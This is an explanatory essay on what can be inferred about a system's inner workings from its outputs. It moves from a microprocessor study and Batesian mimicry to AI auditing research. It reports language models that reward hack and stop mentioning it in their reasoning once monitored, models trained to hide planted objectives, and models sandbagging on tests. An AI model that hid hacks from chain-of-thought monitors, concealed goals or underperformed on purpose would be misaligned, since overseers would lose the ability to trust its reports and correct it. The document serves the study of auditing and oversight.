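In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, running the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with the cells of a human brain.

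In one experiment, Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling transistors one at a time and checking whether each game would still start. Some transistors were essential for only one game, but this did not make them "Donkey Kong transistors", because no part of the chip is devoted to Donkey Kong. Each transistor does a general job, and disabling it stops only one game if that game depends on the job in a way the others don't. Saphra has the same worry about the neuron that seems responsible for French. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity was related to the brightness of the screen, although these transistors had no special role in producing the picture. The methods found real patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information, and collecting more of the same data would not have helped much.

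This shows that complete recordings and a standard set of experiments aren't enough to understand a chip, although it is possible to understand one from the inside, since engineers had done it. Brains differ from chips in many ways, so a method that fails on a chip might do better on a brain, but a researcher who relies on the method needs a reason to expect that.

Even an exhaustive search may find more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough that every candidate explanation can be listed. They found that several circuits (parts of a network) could each reproduce the whole network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms could also match the same network's internal activity.

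Different procedures can produce the same behaviour. For example, there are at least two ways to compute the logical function "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true". One procedure checks whether at least one is true and then rules out the case where both are. Another checks for "*a* but not *b*" and for "*b* but not *a*", and accepts either. Both always give the same answer, but their intermediate results differ. A network with some spare neurons may contain activity that matches both sets of intermediate results, so finding one procedure in the network doesn't rule out the other.

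How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer can use either of two circuits if they predict the same effects for every change she wants to make. But the choice matters if she wants to know whether a network has a hidden goal and only one interpretation includes it. Looking inside still adds evidence that outputs can't, as it did for the two skulls, and training records can help to choose among the remaining explanations.

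### Information that is there but hard to read

Outputs can contain information about their cause even when attempts to recover the cause from them fail. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. The researchers prompt one language model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They finetune a second model, the student, on the numbers. Nothing in the numbers refers to cats, yet the student sometimes takes on the obsession and responds enthusiastically about cats when asked for its favourite animal.

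A model with two weights shows how this is possible. Suppose its answer to a question about cats equals the first weight, and its answer to a question about numbers equals the first weight plus twice the second. The student starts with weights of (0, 0). The cat prompt makes the teacher behave as if its weights were (1, 0), so the teacher answers 1 to both questions. The student is trained only on the teacher's answer about numbers, which is 1 higher than its own. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the student's weights to (0.1, 0.2). Its answer about cats rises from 0 to 0.1 because both answers depend on the first weight.

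A student that used separate weights for the two questions would learn nothing about cats from the same data. This fits Cloud's finding that the effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. The finetuning method may also matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute and limits how the weights can change. The paper focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how it finetunes the models in which Cloud's team found the effect most reliably.

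If the effect does depend on LoRA, that limits which students can pick up the preference for cats, but the numbers still contain the information. A student could not learn to prefer cats in particular from the numbers unless the cat prompt had changed the numbers in some way.

A person reading the numbers is in a worse position than the student. Suppose the cat prompt raises the share of numbers ending in 7 from 10 percent to 11 percent. A list of 10,000 numbers would then have about 100 extra final sevens, more than three times the typical random variation of 30. Someone who knew the normal share and thought to count final sevens could tell that something had changed. To infer that the prompt was about cats, she would also need to know how often the teacher produces numbers ending in 7 when its prompt is about cats, dogs, owls or nothing in particular. She could learn this by running the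 teacher with each prompt, but not from the list alone.

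## When outputs are shaped by being observed

The cat prompt changed those lists of numbers, but nothing selected the changes for their effect on a reader. By contrast, selection favoured a hoverfly's stripes for their effect on animals that infer danger from stripes. Hoverflies cannot sting, but many have the black and yellow bands of a wasp. Birds that have learned to avoid wasps tend to leave them alone, so flies that looked more like wasps survived more often. Biologists call this Batesian mimicry, after Henry Walter Bates, who described it in Amazonian butterflies in 1862. The premise of Independence fails here because the observer is part of the selection process.

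Stripes can still be useful evidence to a bird. Suppose a bird gains 1 unit by eating a harmless fly and loses 4 by attacking a wasp. If a fraction *p* of striped insects are wasps, attacking benefits the bird on average only when 1 − *p* is greater than 4*p*, so *p* must be below 0.2. A bird should avoid stripes even if three quarters of striped insects are harmless. If flies become so common that *p* drops below 0.2, birds do better by attacking, and the stripes no longer protect the flies or the wasps.

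An entomologist can tell a hoverfly from a wasp because the hoverfly has two wings and the wasp has four. Birds probably can't count the wings on a moving insect, so they have put little selection pressure on wing number. Some hoverflies do wave their dark front legs the way wasps wave their antennae, a movement that birds can see.

### Signals that are costly to fake

The standard explanation of why some signals stay informative is that faking them costs more than it gains. The economist Michael Spence applied this to education in 1973. Suppose employers pay graduates 50 more than other workers, and a degree costs a capable worker 30 in money and effort but a less capable one 70. Only capable workers will get the degree, so employers can infer ability from it even if the course taught nothing. In general, the signal works when

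cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a faker.

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that animal displays such as the peacock's tail work similarly, because only a healthy male can sustain one. A high cost doesn't make a signal reliable if it is the same for everyone. If the degree cost everybody 30, everybody would get it. Other signals are reliable because of a physical limit. A small toad, for example, has trouble croaking as deeply as a large one.

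Increasing the reward for a signal can make it uninformative. If the extra pay for graduates rises from 50 to 80, less capable workers also gain from getting a degree, so it no longer distinguishes them from more capable ones. This is one way Goodhart's law can arise. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. A measure can still be informative when people are aiming for it, as the degree would be with extra pay of 60, so the popular version of the law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is too strong. How much information a measure loses depends on how hard people try to change it and how easily they can do so without changing the thing it measures.

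### Hidden by accident or by selection

The rounded hornfels edge misled Taipale about a tool's use by accident. She could learn to read such edges better by collecting hornfels reference tools, and doing so would not make later hornfels flakes harder to read. The dealer who grinds stones to look like knives is a worse problem, because if collectors start checking for wear as well as sharpness, he has a reason to add wear.

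An output that selection has shaped to hide its cause tends to change when the observer's test changes. Nobody has to intend this, but it happens only if observation influences which variants survive. An entomologist can study hoverflies for a lifetime without making them better mimics, as long as her judgements don't affect which flies breed. Similarly, observation can shape a trained AI system's outputs in this way only if a person's or an automatic grader's reading of them affects the training.

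### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers read a model's chain of thought partly to catch *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a task by taking a shortcut that defeats its purpose. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers used one language model to read the reasoning of another as it wrote code. This caught far more reward hacking than watching only the coding model's actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model. The researchers then made the monitor's judgment part of the coding model's reward. The coding model behaved better after light training, but after heavier training it kept hacking and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

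Google later ran a version of this experiment by mistake when it applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well, according to Dragan and Popa (2026) in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The training run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In the first two rows of the table, the starting level is set at 100.

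| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that shortcuts became more common, but someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working and that shortcuts had fallen by about 61 percent.

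A more careful reader might have counted the shortcuts the model mentioned at all, instead of the words it used. Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start and their number rose by 26 percent, in line with the signs in the solutions. The model would have mentioned 89 shortcuts at the start and 80 at the end, while the unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. This reader would also have been wrong, because she would have reported a modest improvement when the total number of shortcuts had risen.

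The reasoning was still useful evidence, however. Suppose honest solutions mention shortcuts 1 percent of the time. A mention then favours hacking over honesty by about 89 to 1 at the start of training and 64 to 1 at the end. The penalty did little to weaken that evidence because it gave the model no reason to mention shortcuts it hadn't taken. Not mentioning a shortcut became much weaker evidence of honesty, lowering the odds of hacking by a factor of nine at the start but less than three at the end.

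Google also had evidence about the cause, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after it hid the reasoning. The behavioural selection model would lead us to expect this, since a shortcut taken silently was more likely to escape the penalty. The odds that a hack was silent rose by a factor of 4.5, an increase that an advantage of 1.5 percent per round would produce in 100 rounds. Dragan and Popa's post cites the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

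### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that researchers disagree about how much a chain of thought reveals, even when nobody has penalised it. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that writing out reasoning makes models more accurate, but says the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps. In another study, between 30 and 60 percent of the steps written by leading open models had very little effect on their answers to mathematics questions.

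Kambhampati compares the text to words a person mumbles to jog his memory. The words may help him find the answer without describing how he found it. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to describe their reasoning faithfully.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees. He told the magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would", and pointed to the chain of thought OpenAI had released for a proof about the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. He also dismissed an earlier critical study by Apple researchers, blaming its results on a quirk in models that are now obsolete. The critics accept that findings about small open models may not apply to the newest ones.

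Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. Alongside the proof, OpenAI released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. A text prepared for readers can show that an argument is sound, but it is poor evidence of how a network found the argument.

The critics have shown that a model's written reasoning can have no effect on its answer, but not that this is always the case. The study of individual steps implies that many of them do affect the answer. Those steps are harder to fake, much as costly signals are, because a model that needs an intermediate result and writes down a false one will probably get the wrong answer. This doesn't protect against false steps on tasks that the model could do without writing anything.

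A model's words can also help to catch reward hacking without being a faithful description, as long as they differ when the model hacks. They did in 89 percent of the hacks at the start of Google's run.

Future models may produce less text to read. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some reasoning outside the usual sequence of steps. Models may also differ in how much they can control what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not yet exist.

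### Searching for a planted objective

Finding a hidden objective is harder than catching a known kind of shortcut, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find one. They trained a language model to do whatever would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even where the scoring was faulty. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective.

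Three teams could examine the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not. The successful teams found evidence in the model's answers to unusual prompts, interpretable features of its internal activity, and training documents that described the supposed flaws of reward models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites this contrast as a reason to think that access matters.

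The comparison between teams is suggestive, but only one team lacked access to the weights and training data, and the others had both, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The training documents also made the search easier than it might be elsewhere, since an objective that arose without anyone describing it would leave no such documents to find.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made the comparison repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

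| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus the model's continuations of many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus messages the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

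The best results came from using only the model's outputs, of a kind that the training against confession had not mainly targeted. One behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. An investigator who didn't claim to work there would see nothing odd, and ordinary conversation rarely exposed the behaviour. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users from Anthropic. Using this clue, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

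Extra evidence sometimes made the investigator perform worse. Models adjusted for honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time investigating them. Tools for reading internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it on some of the others. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained into the model, ranging from an average of 51.3 percent across the tools for one type of training to 22.2 percent for another. Nobody knows which type a naturally occurring objective would resemble.

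Every AuditBench model was hiding something, so we can learn little from these figures about false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit at the UK AI Security Institute that included models with nothing to hide. The auditors had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or underperforming on tests to conceal their abilities. They classified one correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three that weren't sandbagging. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, still slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the false alarms show why auditors need to know how suspicious an ordinary model looks.

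How much can be learned from outputs also depends on the question. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks as auditors for three tasks and varied the information they received. In the first task, the auditor measured how differently a classifier treats two groups. It needed almost nothing besides outputs, because this measure is the difference between the groups' average outputs. In the second, the auditor had to detect a developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different query. With only the reported answers, it did no better than guessing, however many it received.

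The last task was to spot lies by large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by how often it rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.50. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 examples and no access to the model's internal layers, 0.92 with 100 examples and access to one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and access to one layer. More examples partly made up for the lack of access in this task, but they didn't help at all in the previous one.

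### Evidence that training had no reason to shape

An auditor can look for the equivalent of the hoverfly's wings, a feature that differs between the hypotheses and was under no selection pressure to be disguised. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions may be such a feature. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected such answers from 14 AuditBench models. For each model, they trained a fresh copy of the underlying model (the student) on those answers, then questioned the student about itself.

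Under the most direct questioning, the original models admitted their hidden behaviour 22 percent of the time on average. The students admitted it 65 percent of the time, with each measured at the point in training when it did so most often. A separate AI auditor was given three of a model's answers and no list of possible behaviours. It named at least the topic of the behaviour in 78 percent of trials for the students and 38 percent for the originals. The students seem to have learned the behaviour more readily than the habit of denying it.

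Most of this information was not visible in the answers. When Prasanna and colleagues removed every answer that openly showed the behaviour, the students' confession rates did not change significantly. One model's hidden behaviour was to become much peppier as a conversation went on, which no single answer can show. Its student still described the behaviour in more than 80 percent of its replies, compared with 22.5 percent for the original. As with the numbers and the cats, the effect was much weaker when the student came from a different base model.

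Students of a model with no hidden behaviours falsely confessed at most 1.5 percent of the time for 12 of the 14 behaviours. The rate was 16.5 percent for the other two, wanting users to become attached and self-promotion, so a confession to either is weaker evidence. The student of the model that did seek attachment confessed to it every time, so the likelihood ratio for that behaviour is only about 6 to 1.

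These models had learned not to confess, but none was working out how to pass an audit. Prasanna and colleagues point out that no existing test model reliably and strategically evades audits. A more capable model might also conceal its objective in its ordinary answers, or its student might learn to conceal it too.

Researchers can also record what a system does instead of reading its explanations. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable shortcuts into programming tasks so that software can record when an agent takes one. This method would have exposed the rise in silent hacking that the reasoning in Google's run did not show, at least for the planted shortcuts. It can't detect shortcuts that nobody thought of, and it would become somewhat less independent if developers began to train models on its results.

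Internal activity is useful for a similar reason, since training usually scores a model's outputs and not the activity behind them. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two families of models. In all six paired runs, the internal feature that best separated conversations showing the objective from ordinary ones corresponded to the planted objective. However, the method needs conversations that show the objective, and an auditor with no suspicions may not have any.

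A detector that reads internal activity can also learn to detect the wrong thing. Goyal and colleagues trained lie detectors that, with full access and the most data, scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The training lies came from models instructed to deceive, so the detectors may partly have learned to recognise the instruction. This problem is separate from the ambiguity of mechanisms inside a network, and testing on several kinds of lie at least reveals it.

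Training records can show whether training favored a change in a model's outputs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Applied to a run like Google's, the method might separate the reward for taking shortcuts from the reward for not mentioning them. If the model mentioned shortcuts less often over time, a developer could then check whether the penalty had discouraged taking shortcuts or mentioning them.
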